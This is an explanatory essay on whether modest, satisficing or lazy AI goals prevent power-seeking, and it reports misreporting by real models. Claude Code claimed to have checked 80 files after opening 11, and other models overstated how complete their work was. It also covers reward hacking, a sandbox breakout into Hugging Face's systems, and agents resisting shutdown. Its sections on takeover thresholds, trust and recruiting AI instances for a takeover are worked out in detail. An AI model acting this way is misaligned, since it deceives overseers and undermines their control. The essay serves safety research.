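One way to avoid extreme plans is to make them unlikely to be chosen. Arbital describes a design by Jessica Taylor called a quantilizer, which draws at random from, for example, the top 1% of possible outcomes, weighted by how likely those outcomes were to begin with. A plan that nobody would expect under normal circumstances therefore has little chance of being drawn. Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer doesn't rate rewriting itself into a maximiser as equally good, because a maximiser would narrow the future down too far. However, if good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer will probably fall short of them. The starting weights also matter,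 since Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers that weight every outcome equally.

SatisfIA, a volunteer research project led by Jobst Heitzig, instead gives its agents the goal of making the expected total of some quantity equal to a set value, called an aspiration. An agent that has to average exactly 9 generally can't maximise, whereas a satisficer with a target of "at least 9" may still do so.

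Before acting, the agent uses its model of the world to calculate the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach from each state. It can meet any aspiration between the two. The crudest way is to toss a weighted coin and then either maximise or minimise the total. SatisfIA warns that this would be catastrophic. An agent asked to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Armstrong's agent that kept its utility within a range had the same flaw.

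The project's algorithm avoids extremes unless they are necessary. At each step it selects one action whose expected result is at or below the aspiration and another whose expected result is at or above it. It sets the odds of choosing each so that the average expected result equals the aspiration, then picks one at random using those odds and carries it out. It then calculates a new aspiration for the state it has reached.

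In one of the project's examples, an agent goes to a market for apples and can buy one or two packs of three. Walking always gets it there. Public transport gets it there two times in three, and otherwise it comes home with nothing. If its aspiration is 3 apples, public transport is feasible, since the agent can expect anything from 2 to 4 apples that way. When it arrives, it has to average 4.5 apples to make up for the times it doesn't, so it tosses a coin between one pack and two. It ends up with 0, 3 or 6 apples, each with a probability of one third. Walking and buying one pack would give it 3 apples every time. Both plans meet the aspiration, because it concerns only the average number of apples.

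SatisfIA proves that this method always achieves the aspiration in expectation if the world model is correct and the aspiration is feasible. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to goals with several parts, such as buying ten apples or oranges in total for no more than a euro each. The paper assumes that the world is finite, that the agent can observe it fully and has a model of it, and that the agent never returns to an earlier state.

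Usually only one policy, or a few similar ones, will maximise a quantity, but a great many will hit a moderate target. Designers can use this freedom to choose safer policies. An agent that looked only at how close its expected total was to the target would still be retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, so any extra safety has to come from how the agent chooses among the policies that succeed.

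Simple rules for making that choice can go wrong, as another of the project's examples shows. An agent has a week to end up with fourteen apples and can pick or eat at most six a day. SatisfIA first tried a rule that keeps the agent's aspiration near the middle of what is still feasible, and the agent picked the maximum on each of the first two days. Under a rule against large changes on any one day, the agent put off picking for four days and then had to pick the maximum on the last two. With the two rules added together, the agent still picked six apples on the first day. All three rules are based only on the next step, so the project is working on measures that account for later steps. It also advises against strictly minimising any such measure, because an agent could also optimise a flawed safety measure too hard.

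These guarantees are hard to transfer to current AI systems. SatisfIA requires designers to write the decision algorithm themselves and keep it separate from the world model, which rules out using a single trained network for everything, as today's language models do. The design also leaves Armstrong's original worry unresolved, because an agent could meet its aspiration by causing another system to maximise. SatisfIA's researchers recognise that they would need a rule against this, but leave it outside the scope of their work.

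## Whether a lazy system avoids large effects

An AI system whose objective penalizes effort might avoid extreme plans without anyone having to choose its target carefully. Such a lazy agent picks the option with the highest V − cE, where V is value, E is effort and c is the penalty per unit of effort. It stops working when the next unit of effort would add no more than c to the value.

Taking power is a lot of work, which gives a lazy AI a reason to avoid it. Suppose an AI's task is worth 1 point, and doing it in the ordinary way has a 99% chance of success. Seizing control of everything that could interfere would raise the chance to 99.9%, a gain of 0.009 points. If the takeover needs 1,000 units of effort, each penalised by 0.001 points, the total penalty is 1 point, more than a hundred times the gain. The lazy agent therefore wouldn't attempt it, though a bounded-utility maximiser with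 no effort penalty would if the attempt carried no risk.

The penalty also weakens the agent's reason to keep running. Once the task is finished, more work adds a penalty and no reward, so the agent loses nothing by being off. But if the task is unfinished and the agent expects a net 0.7 points from it, the agent will resist shutdown whenever resisting is sure to work and the penalty for resisting is below 0.7 points.

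How well laziness restrains a system therefore depends on how much the system can gain by acting. A far-sighted wireheaded system, with a discount factor of 0.99, can gain about 41 points by making its reward safer. If each unit of work subtracts 0.001 points, even a lazy system would do up to about 41,000 units for that gain, about 41 times the work needed for the takeover in the example.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think laziness would make a very capable AI safe. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that a more able agent gets larger effects from the same effort, and that a lazy agent may build a hard-working one. They also predict that laziness wouldn't survive the training an AI needs for hard tasks, and that companies won't build lazy AIs. Readers can check the first two arguments against the effort model, but only evidence about real systems and companies can settle the predictions.

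### Larger effects for the same effort

Lazy people aren't necessarily easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe asking people who claim to have no vast ambitions whether they would accept a friendly genie's offer to wipe out malaria, if the genie truthfully listed the side effects. Such people may leave the world alone mainly because changing it is hard, and changing it gets easier with more intelligence and resources.

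The effort model supports this for an agent that always has some use for more. Suppose an effect of size x is worth √x points, so that each addition is worth less than the one before, and each unit of effort subtracts 0.5 points. An agent that gets one unit of effect from each unit of effort does best with 1 unit of effort, which gives an effect of size 1. An agent that gets ten units of effect from each unit of effort does best with 10 units of effort, which gives an effect of size 100. Both agents are equally averse to effort, but the more capable one works ten times as hard because each unit of its effort achieves more.

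If the agent wants an effect of size 1 and has no use for anything larger, a tenfold increase in ability only cuts its effort to a tenth. But a large action can still be worthwhile for a modest goal if it takes little enough effort. In the takeover example, an AI skilful enough to seize control with 5 units of effort instead of 1,000 would lose 0.005 points for the effort and gain 0.009. It's unclear whether a takeover would ever be that easy for any system, since people would fight back and make it harder.

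### Building a harder-working helper

In the delegation argument, a very lazy person has the chance to create a servant who will do all their work from then on. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a lazy AI to likewise create something to do its work.

Suppose a task is worth 1 and takes 0.3 units of effort if the agent does the work itself. The agent could instead build a helper with 0.05 units of effort, and the helper would use 0.5 units on the task.

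| What the agent does | Net value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Does the work itself | 0.70 |
| Builds a helper and ignores the helper's effort | 0.95 |
| Builds a helper and counts the helper's effort as its own | 0.45 |
| Builds a helper, ignores its effort, but spends 0.3 checking it | 0.65 |

If the agent doesn't have to check the helper's work, it builds the helper when it gives the helper's effort less than half the weight of its own. If it does have to check, but ignores the helper's effort, it builds the helper when checking takes an effort of less than 0.25. So the argument depends on whose effort the penalty covers, how much effort delegation takes, and whether the agent can trust the helper.

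The effort of checking is the weaker of the two obstacles. If the agent needs to check the helper only once, it spends the 0.3 once and can then reuse the helper. Over two tasks, working alone brings 1.4, while building and checking a helper brings 1.65. If the agent also counts the helper's effort, reuse doesn't help in the same way, because the helper spends another 0.5 on every task.

A lazy agent also has little reason to build its helper carefully. If it skips the check and the helper has a one in five chance of going badly wrong, delegating is still worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, which beats 0.7. The agent counts every failure as a lost task worth 0, whether the helper merely breaks down or seriously harms people.

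Designers could try to extend the penalty to everyone's effort. The agent would then build a helper only if that reduced the total amount of work, for instance if the helper could do the task with an effort of 0.2. But everyone's effort is hard to define, because it would have to include the helper's own helpers, programs that copy themselves onto other people's computers, and perhaps a thousand people the AI had persuaded to do its job. Even a perfect count would measure work, not consequences. An agent that maximises reward might also find it easier to tamper with the effort meter than to save effort, since the meter is part of its reward channel.

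Yudkowsky and Soares add in their shorter answer on If Anyone Builds It that a lazy AI wouldn't mind "curing" its own laziness if this took little effort. Their argument resembles Armstrong's that a satisficer may rewrite itself as a maximiser, and it works better for a satisficer than for an agent with an effort penalty. Such an agent might score a quick job at 5 and a thorough one at 2, but it would do the thorough job if it lost its laziness. If it foresees this and counts its later effort as its own, it will refuse the cure. It might still build a helper, because it wouldn't count the helper's effort as its own.

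### Whether laziness would survive training

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a huge multinational project to train a smart AI to be lazy. Its practice problems would penalise the AI for doing too much, for trying hard unnecessarily, and for persisting when a problem took too much effort. They predict that this training would produce only "a surface patch". The AI might talk and behave lazily, and might even say no when somebody suggests building a servant. But they don't expect the laziness to last once developers have pushed the AI until it can cure cancer, or once it starts to reflect on and modify itself.

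Their main reason is that planning to "Push on reality in the following direction" is simpler and more stable than planning to push only a little and without building anything that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem. It is a claim about what kind of system training produces, and the effort model can't show whether it is true.

This argument has some merit. A limit on effort needs several parts to work. In the helper example, the agent's decision reverses if the helper's effort isn't counted. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence, because an AI that gives up after a few failed attempts doesn't solve them.

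On the other hand, V − cE is not much more complicated than V. Limited computing time also favors saving effort on hard problems, since an AI that can't abandon a dead end will run out of time. A trained network may not contain anything as simple as either formula. It could have thousands of separate habits about when to continue and when to stop, in which case knowing which formula is shorter wouldn't help anyone predict what it will do.

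Experiments could make the prediction more precise. Researchers could train a model with an effort penalty on easy tasks, then train it further on hard tasks without the penalty, and measure how quickly its thrift disappears compared with other trained traits. They could penalise one kind of effort, such as the length of its reasoning, and see whether the model also economises on others, such as running programs. They could also offer it helpers whose work doesn't count towards the penalty. If the model stayed thrifty in all these tests, the surface-patch prediction would look weaker, though a later and much more capable system might still behave differently.

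The closest existing evidence suggests that models don't easily learn to match effort to the task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that on tasks a model could solve at every effort setting, it used far more resources on the high setting than on the low one, with no gain in success. Turning off reasoning didn't eliminate the effort, because the model then took more steps. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) describes similar behavior in many agents, which gather as much context as they can and then try to eliminate every conceivable risk, even on simple tasks.

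Models are also worse at holding back than at acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of similar tasks, where the right response was to act in one task and refrain in the other. Accuracy was on average 21 percentage points higher on the tasks that called for action. The tasks that all 17 models solved made up 36% of those that called for action, but only 9% of those that called for restraint.

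These results fit the idea that "push hard" comes more naturally, but they only weakly support it, because developers mostly train agents to complete tasks. A model with little practice at stopping may be bad at it even if stopping is easy to learn. Researchers have also found models stopping too early. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) cites earlier work in which models thought too much about easy questions and too little about hard ones, abandoning promising approaches. An agent that weighed value against effort would be more likely to think less about easy questions and more about hard ones.

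### Low effort in current models

The prediction about companies is partly right. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort setting of its programming agent, Claude Code, from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company reversed the change a month later, after users said they preferred to have high effort by default and choose low effort for simple tasks.

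Customers will pay for an AI that saves effort on request, but they don't want one that is lazy about everything. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic let users of its chat website control how much effort the model puts into a task. Reducing effort this way saves time and money, and the user can undo it, but it was never meant to restrain an AI whose goals differ from its users'.

Models also cut corners without being asked to. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports a case described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. It claimed to have done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

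Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.5 and, less severely, in Opus 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, the models skipped parts, claimed to have finished and made up excuses for stopping. They tended to skip the harder parts, especially those that a program couldn't easily check. If the user asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted at once that they hadn't.

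Some apparent laziness doesn't come from a model's goals. Besides the lower effort setting, Anthropic found a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, leaving it without a record of why it was doing things. Anthropic had also instructed the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail, which lowered performance by 3% on one test. The company fixed the bug and withdrew the instruction.

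Developers often add a length penalty during training so that models don't waste computing power. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common version, in which a correct answer scores 1 − λn and a wrong one scores 0, where n is the number of tokens (the word fragments a model writes) and λ is a small penalty for each. With λ at 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.8 and one of 6,000 tokens scores 0.4. If the short attempt is right 60% of the time and the long one 90%, the short one averages 0.48 and the long one 0.36, so training favours the short attempt even though it is wrong more often.

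This differs from the effort model because a wrong answer earns 0 however long it is, so a model that is certain to fail gains nothing by giving up early. But the penalty can easily teach a model to skip work if the grader doesn't notice. Suppose opening each file lowers the reward by 0.01 and the grader reads only the final report. A model that opens 11 files and claims to have opened 80 earns 0.89, while one that opens all 80 earns 0.20.

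Length penalties can make answers too short. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that accuracy collapses once a strong penalty pushes answers below the length a model needs. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models for long answers in several parts. When the models always chose the most likely next token, no answer had both the full length and all the parts. The paper suggests that earlier attempts to curb wordiness may have made models too terse. In Nolan's article, Bengio and Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, also blame pressure to save computing power.

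### A preference or a habit

A length penalty might give a model a habit of stopping early on tasks like those in its training, or a general dislike of work. Only the general dislike would be much reason to expect the model to hold back in a new situation, such as a chance to seize power.

When researchers let models choose their tasks, the choices look more like boredom with tedious work than a general dislike of work. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) offered 20 models shorter and longer versions of the same task. The models usually preferred the shorter version if the task was tedious, but not if it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models. Among models that reason before answering, this was partly because the more capable ones chose longer creative tasks more often.

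Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which researchers varied the difficulty of tasks while keeping their other features the same. The model slightly preferred harder tasks, though not the very hardest. Yet in everyday use inside the company, it often exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. The two findings are compatible, because choosing a task from a description is different from being several hours into one. But together they make it hard to attribute the skipped work to a dislike of difficulty.

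*The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, gives the best evidence for a deeper tendency to avoid effort. One test measured how often a model guessed what a piece of code did instead of tracing it. Opus 4.7 guessed 25% of the time and Opus 4.8 never did. But people who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it stopped early. In one three-day conversation, it kept reporting that it was watching an automated test run when its monitoring had lapsed. Anthropic warned that its tests were short and simple and didn't predict behaviour on long tasks well.

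This may be the kind of superficial fix that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, except that here the superficial trait is diligence rather than laziness. Training made the model diligent in the behaviour the tests covered, but some of its laziness remained elsewhere. This supports their view that training often fails to instil a trait deeply, but not the view that pushing hard is fundamental and laziness fades.

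Even so, the laziness may not last, because developers want to get rid of it. Redwood Research gave about a 70% chance that the problems it described would shrink greatly within a year, and was more confident of this for premature stopping than for overselling. Anthropic reports in its card for Mythos 5.1 that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it has completed a task.

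Another explanation is that models skip work because skipping it scores well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that length penalties and poor oversight could make careless, low-effort work the best strategy for a model that aims only to do well in training. Such a model would work very hard on tasks where effort improved its score, so its low effort on other tasks would be no reason to expect restraint on those.

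In Nolan's article, Bengio describes reward hacking as a sort of laziness, in which a model takes the easiest route despite its instructions. Nolan reports an extreme case at OpenAI, where two models in a cybersecurity test broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because one of them had inferred that the answers might be there. An effort penalty would not have discouraged this if stealing the answers took less work than working them out.

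## How much power it takes to protect a modest goal

A wireheaded system, or a satisficer that has reached its target, could already have everything it wants and only want to keep it. Such a system has some reason to guard what it has, but wanting protection is very different from wanting to rule a country. Estimates of how much power it would take from people range from almost none to all of it.

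### Leaving with the button

A system whose only goal is to have its reward button pressed needs the button, something to press it, a power source and enough of a computer to register the reward. A war with humanity would put the button at risk, but the system could instead leave the rest of itself behind and travel into empty space, where nobody would have much reason to look for it.

A small threat from people justifies attacking them only if the system is almost certain to win. A critic can answer that even a tiny chance of people coming after the button is a reason to get rid of them, but trying to do so could also lose the system its button. If leaving carries a 1% chance of losing the button and attacking carries a 5% chance, the system would leave. It would attack if the chance of failure were one in ten thousand.

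The power source also runs down eventually, and how much this matters depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, the first 1,000 steps hold 99.996% of the reward the system could ever get. A battery that lasts 1,000 steps is therefore nearly as good as one that lasts forever, and the system would not fight for more energy if fighting carried more than about a 1 in 23,000 chance of losing everything. A system that values every step equally would get twice as much reward from twice the energy, so it would always have a use for more. It might also want a faster processor, to fit more rewards into each year. But if it can alter its own hardware, it might find a way to register the equivalent of endless rewards in an instant and have no further use for time or energy.

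Leaving would also be hard, because a system in a data centre has no spacecraft and its owners would probably object to losing it. It would have to bargain with people, deceive them or overpower them just to leave.

If an AI left, its makers would still want a working product. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and doesn't bother anyone. The company that built it would call this a failure and build a new AI. Dai makes the same point about replacement, but here the replacement could also threaten the AI that left. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence may build another, which could be a serious rival to the first even if people aren't. He expects that killing everyone would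 be easier than monitoring people well enough to catch every attempt.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this in a reply to Soares. He thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion. He thought a weak AI has more reason to kill, because it may have no other way to win a conflict or ensure that people aren't a threat. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%.

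Christiano's numbers concern whether people would survive, not whether they would keep any power. Another participant in that discussion pointed out that an advanced AI society could easily support several superintelligent police officers for every human. People living under such a force might be comfortable, but they couldn't build a rival AI or switch off the existing one. Protecting a modest goal might therefore take very few resources and still require taking away people's control over AI.

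### One preference that never runs out

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a satisfied AI is unlikely. People's desire for oxygen is usually easy to satisfy. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but few people stockpile oxygen at home. The desire for wealth or for a better world is harder to satisfy, and someone who has both kinds of desire will always want something more, however much oxygen there is.

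They expect the same of an AI with many complicated goals. A single preference that is never fully satisfied would be enough to make it want all the resources in the universe. So would a goal it can never be certain of having achieved, as with the bounded-utility maximiser that keeps checking its work, or anything it wanted to defend forever. Even an AI that cared only about keeping one car red could put more energy into defending it against anyone who might paint it blue. An AI with something to protect until the end of time might prepare for aliens who could arrive in millions of years.

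The more goals an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one is insatiable. If it has 100 goals and each has an independent 2% chance of being insatiable, there is an 87% chance that at least one is. This assumes that the AI judges every plan by its total score across all its goals. A trained system with habits that apply only in particular situations may not work that way.

An AI can also want more without being willing to risk much for it. Suppose an AI's satisfied goals are worth 100 points, and one insatiable goal adds a point for every tenfold increase in its energy supply. A billion times more energy would add 9 points. If the AI would lose all its points by trying and failing to get that energy, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 92%.

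The result is very different if the value of the insatiable goal rises in proportion to resources. Suppose each star is worth a billionth of a point. A galaxy of 100 billion stars is then worth 100 points, as much as everything else the AI wants, and a thousand such galaxies are worth 100,000. The AI would gamble everything it had on a chance of about one in a thousand of getting them. So one weak preference can make an AI reckless, but only if more resources keep adding a lot of value.

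Time limits weaken the argument further. An AI that values each year 1% less than the one before would value a reward a million years away at less than 10^-4,000 of the same reward today, so it has no reason to prepare for distant aliens. A star that takes 1,000 years to reach would count for about 0.00004 of its present value. An AI that wants only a high score on a task that ends in an hour has no use for other stars, though it may have one for the computer that calculates the score. An effort penalty would also limit how elaborate an AI's defences became.

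Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that could be satisfied might still be deadly. It might want a whole solar system, or see people as competitors for one. Its expansion would also begin on Earth, where the nearest raw materials are, and it could make the planet uninhabitable without wishing to harm anyone. They compare this with chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them, because people also want land and timber.

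The size of space doesn't solve this problem, because an AI could take the Earth's resources as well as those in space. Yudkowsky calculates that a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would lose only about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send everyone $77. This is a good reply to the claim that a resource-hungry AI would spare the Earth because it would lose so little energy by doing so. It doesn't apply to a system for which the output of one power station is enough, because that system would have no reason to build the shell.

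Christiano also objects that when keeping people alive takes so few resources, even a slight preference for doing so would be enough for an AI to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals and honouring gods they don't believe in. Soares thinks getting an AI to care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

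### A theorem about fixed goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines mathematically when a capable AI with a fixed goal produces a disaster. In the paper's model, a true reward function scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1 according to what the AI's designers want. The designers can't fully specify this function, so the AI gets an approximation called the proxy reward. The AI knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the AI brought it about.

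They define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. A robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, which would be much worse. An outcome is catastrophic if it scores below a safety threshold that lies between the scores of these two outcomes.

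Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain if the AI is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V, ε)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over possible environments. V is the safety threshold, and ε is a slight overestimate of the true score from maximising a random reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how different a coin with a chance V of heads is from one with a chance ε.

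If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a trillion, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 trillion bits of information about what people want, or about 290 gigabytes. The number is so large because D is divided by p. This division accounts for the long list of safe outcomes the AI needs, most of which will probably turn out to be unattainable.

The theorem assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one peaceful world is good would not help predict the score of a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes can share a score, and argue that the amount of information required would usually still be enormous. Both versions assume that the true scores are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. That is doubtful, since people tend to value worlds that resemble the present one,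 and an AI can keep the world much as it is by leaving it alone.

The theorem covers rewards that are capped at some limit, because the proxy can be any function of outcomes. But a cap can leave many outcomes tied for the maximum, and the result then depends on how the agent chooses among them. The agent in the paper goes down a fixed list of possible outcomes and takes the first one it can achieve. The order of the list does not depend on what people value or how much the agent would have to change.

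If the reward were always 1, a real system might do nothing, since it would have nothing to gain. The agent in the paper would steer the world towards whichever attainable result came first on the list, as if it had a random goal. The theorem doesn't cover agents that break ties by doing as little as possible, satisficers (because they don't maximise), or lazy agents whose effort isn't part of the outcome. It applies more naturally to a capped maximiser that can always become slightly more certain of success, because exact ties are less common.

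The theorem also doesn't show that such an AI would seize power, since a catastrophe in this model is a very bad score by human standards. The paper presents its results as applying to any objective that current development methods produce. But it acknowledges that a deployed model with fixed parameters isn't explicitly optimising such an objective, and it leaves open when these models are safe.

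Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. It concerns an agent that is penalized for departing from a harmless but uninformed policy. Under a mild condition, some combination of penalty level and proxy will let the agent do better than that policy, even if the proxy contains very little information. In their model, then, a badly specified goal that could be disastrous in a very capable agent can be useful in one of limited ability.

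### The price of trusting people

Capability matters differently for a system that people are willing to satisfy, because it affects whether the system can do better by force. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if people couldn't build robustly safe AIs, they might build ones with demands that are easy to satisfy, and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by successful aggression. Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, distinguishes an AI's incentives to take over from its ability to plan and the content of its goals. An AI could have the ability to plan a takeover and goals that a takeover would serve, and still be better off cooperating.

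*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* quantifies this incentive with a takeover threshold. Complete satisfaction has a value of 1, and a failed takeover has a value of 0. If people offer the system a share s of what it wants, and it believes with probability t that they will deliver, it gains from a takeover attempt only if its chance of success exceeds s × t. A system that is offered 99% of what it wants, and is 95% sure of getting it, needs a chance of success above about 94%. If it is only 60% sure, the threshold falls to about 59%.

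If the system keeps a share f after a failed attempt, it gains from trying when its chance of success exceeds (s × t − f)/(1 − f). The table shows this threshold.

| Trust that people will deliver | 99% offered, nothing after failure | 60% offered, nothing after failure | 99% offered, half kept after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 57% | 88% |
| 80% | 79% | 48% | 58% |
| 60% | 59% | 36% | 19% |

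Being lenient after a failed takeover matters little if the system trusts its developers, but a lot if it doesn't. With 60% trust, receiving half the reward after failure is enough to make a takeover attempt with a one-in-five chance of success attractive.

How confident the system must be that a takeover would succeed also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people will permanently stop delivering. A system that cares only about the next year needs a 98% chance of success before a takeover is worth attempting. A system that cares equally about each of the next 50 years can expect people to deliver in only about 78% of them. If a successful takeover would secure all 50 years, this system needs only about a 77% chance of success. The same concern for lasting reward makes a wireheaded system protect its reward channel.

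A system certain of winning will always gain something from a takeover, because people can't offer it more than complete satisfaction. But the gain may be tiny, and a slight dislike of taking over could outweigh it. If an attempt carries a penalty of 0.03, a system with 99% trust would need a 101% chance of success, so it would never try. With 60% trust, the same penalty only raises the required chance from 59% to 62%. Laziness might therefore be a useful addition to a trustworthy offer, even though it is unreliable alone.

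The system has to estimate both its trust and its chance of success, and it could get either wrong. According to the satiation proposal, today's AIs often confidently attack problems that are too big for them. A similarly overconfident system might attempt a takeover when it had little chance of succeeding. Developers could test its attitude to risk by offering it lotteries, but it may treat stated odds differently from doubts about its own ability.

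It is hard for developers to earn an AI's trust because they have so much influence over what it believes. An AI that remembers developers keeping their promises may suspect that they planted the memory. It may also expect them to stop rewarding it when they no longer need its cooperation. If the AI has other ambitions, satisfying its easily satisfied preferences could make matters worse. The proposal gives the example of an AI whose motivations are 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious. Once it has its reward, its remaining motivation is mostly ambition, though it would still be unusually afraid of getting caught and losing the reward.

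### Bostrom's tokens

The secret reward tokens in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* are meant to make cooperation the better choice even for an AI that could gain a lot by rebelling later. The next token gives the AI 99% of its possible utility, and all later tokens together give it the remaining 1%. Suppose that a missed token is lost for good and that cooperation has a 1% risk of missing each token. Cooperation is then worth 0.99. If rebellion has a 2% risk of missing the next token but guarantees all the others, it is worth 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 0.98. The AI therefore cooperates, but the difference in expected utility is only about 0.01.

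If the people holding the tokens are slightly less reliable and have a 3% chance of failing to hand each one over, cooperation is worth only 0.97 and the AI rebels. Bostrom recognised this problem in the passage that *Reward button alignment* quotes. He said that the operators might also fail to notice that the AI had done its part, and that the combined risk of such failures might exceed the risk of seizing the tokens. He thought seizing them might be very easy for an AI that people hadn't confined.

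Bostrom also doubted the scheme because it assumes that the operators can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest, which may be hard when they don't understand the work. But he allowed that some unusual considerations might make such schemes more workable than they first appear. For example, an AI that couldn't rule out that it was living in a computer simulation might make very different decisions.

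The same passage describes an incentive that is even easier to provide. An AI could have the goal that nobody ever presses a certain red button, which could be a lump of Play-Doh connected to nothing. The AI would behave well if it believed that serving its operators was the best way to keep the button unpressed. But the goal has no end date, so a sufficiently capable AI, like the one that guards the red car, might decide that the button would be safer if nobody were around to press it.

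### Why modest systems might start out safe

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes fitness-seekers, a class of AIs that want to do well in training or selection. One kind, the reward-seeker, wants a high score on its current task. Others want training to reinforce each of their actions, or want developers to deploy them. In a later analysis for Redwood Research, from May 2026, Alex Mallen argues that fitness-seekers are safer at first than "classic schemers", which pretend to be aligned while pursuing a long-term goal that requires control over the world.

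Mallen's first reason is that many fitness-seekers are unambitious. People can very easily give them a high score, so they have less need to rebel. They are also selfish, in that each running copy, or instance, cares only about its own task. One instance would report another's misbehaviour if doing so improved its own score. If a takeover needs 20 instances and each independently has a 90% chance of joining, all 20 will join only about 12% of the time.

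Fitness-seekers are also fairly easy to notice. A schemer can behave well for years while it waits for an opportunity, but an AI that cares only about the current task has to cheat now or not at all. Developers may therefore see strange and blatant reward hacks before the AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. An AI that wants to be deployed is an exception, since it has a reason to hide its own misbehaviour and perhaps other instances' misbehaviour.

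These advantages depend on how large the AI thinks its task is. Controlling the world would be little help to an instance that has an hour to fix a small bug, and the instance would have to seize control within that hour. But if a company asks an AI to advance the frontier of AI research over several months, the AI has time for a complicated plan and could use a great deal of extra computing power. Mallen suggests giving such AIs smaller tasks, though this would be somewhat less efficient.

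Low ambition creates its own risk, because an AI that is easy to satisfy can be satisfied by people other than its developers. An outsider, or another AI with larger ambitions, could promise it a perfect score in return for help against its developers. The promise would be believable if the plan looked likely to succeed, because keeping it would take almost no resources. A single ambitious instance could therefore recruit many selfish ones, which makes selfishness a much weaker obstacle to a takeover than it appears in the calculation with 20 instances.

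### When force becomes more reliable than people

Mallen uses the term "outcome enforcement" for an AI taking control to make sure it gets what it wants, even if it doesn't want much. The AI compares relying on people, who may change their minds or lose control to somebody else, with arranging the result itself and preventing anyone from interfering. When its abilities are limited, an attempt to take control would probably fail, and the AI would lose the reward it already has. As it becomes more capable, its chance of success rises and at some point is high enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

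The threshold may fall at the same time. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises from 5% to 65% over several years, while its trust in its developers drops from 95% to 60% because they are building more powerful systems that might replace it. At the start, it would need a 94% chance of success but has only 5%. By the end, it needs 59% and has 65%. It could therefore attempt a takeover long before it was sure of winning, without wanting more than it did at the start.

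Developers would have some warning if they saw the AI cheating early on, but they might not use it well. Training the AI against each kind of cheating they caught could produce one that cheats more carefully, as in Cotra's scenario. Years of AI work designed to look good to overseers could also leave developers with little idea of what was happening in their own company. The AI might then be able to take control just by quietly steering the company's projects in another direction.

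Mallen partly doubts that wanting a high score on one task would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. This doubt seems reasonable, because an AI that cares about only one task needs to control the score only while the task lasts, and hacking the grading program would usually be enough. The argument that a modest goal leads to takeover is stronger for AIs that care about their success over years, because they have to worry about everyone who might interfere during that time. Mallen is also unsure whether an AI would still be a fitness-seeker by the time it could take over.

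### Modest goals that don't stay modest

An AI's goals could change after deployment, and Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are especially vulnerable to this. If a reward-seeker finds clear evidence that nobody is calculating a reward for its current work, its goal gives it little guidance. It might carry on as though it were in training, or fall back on other habits. It might also start to reflect on what it really wants, with unpredictable results.

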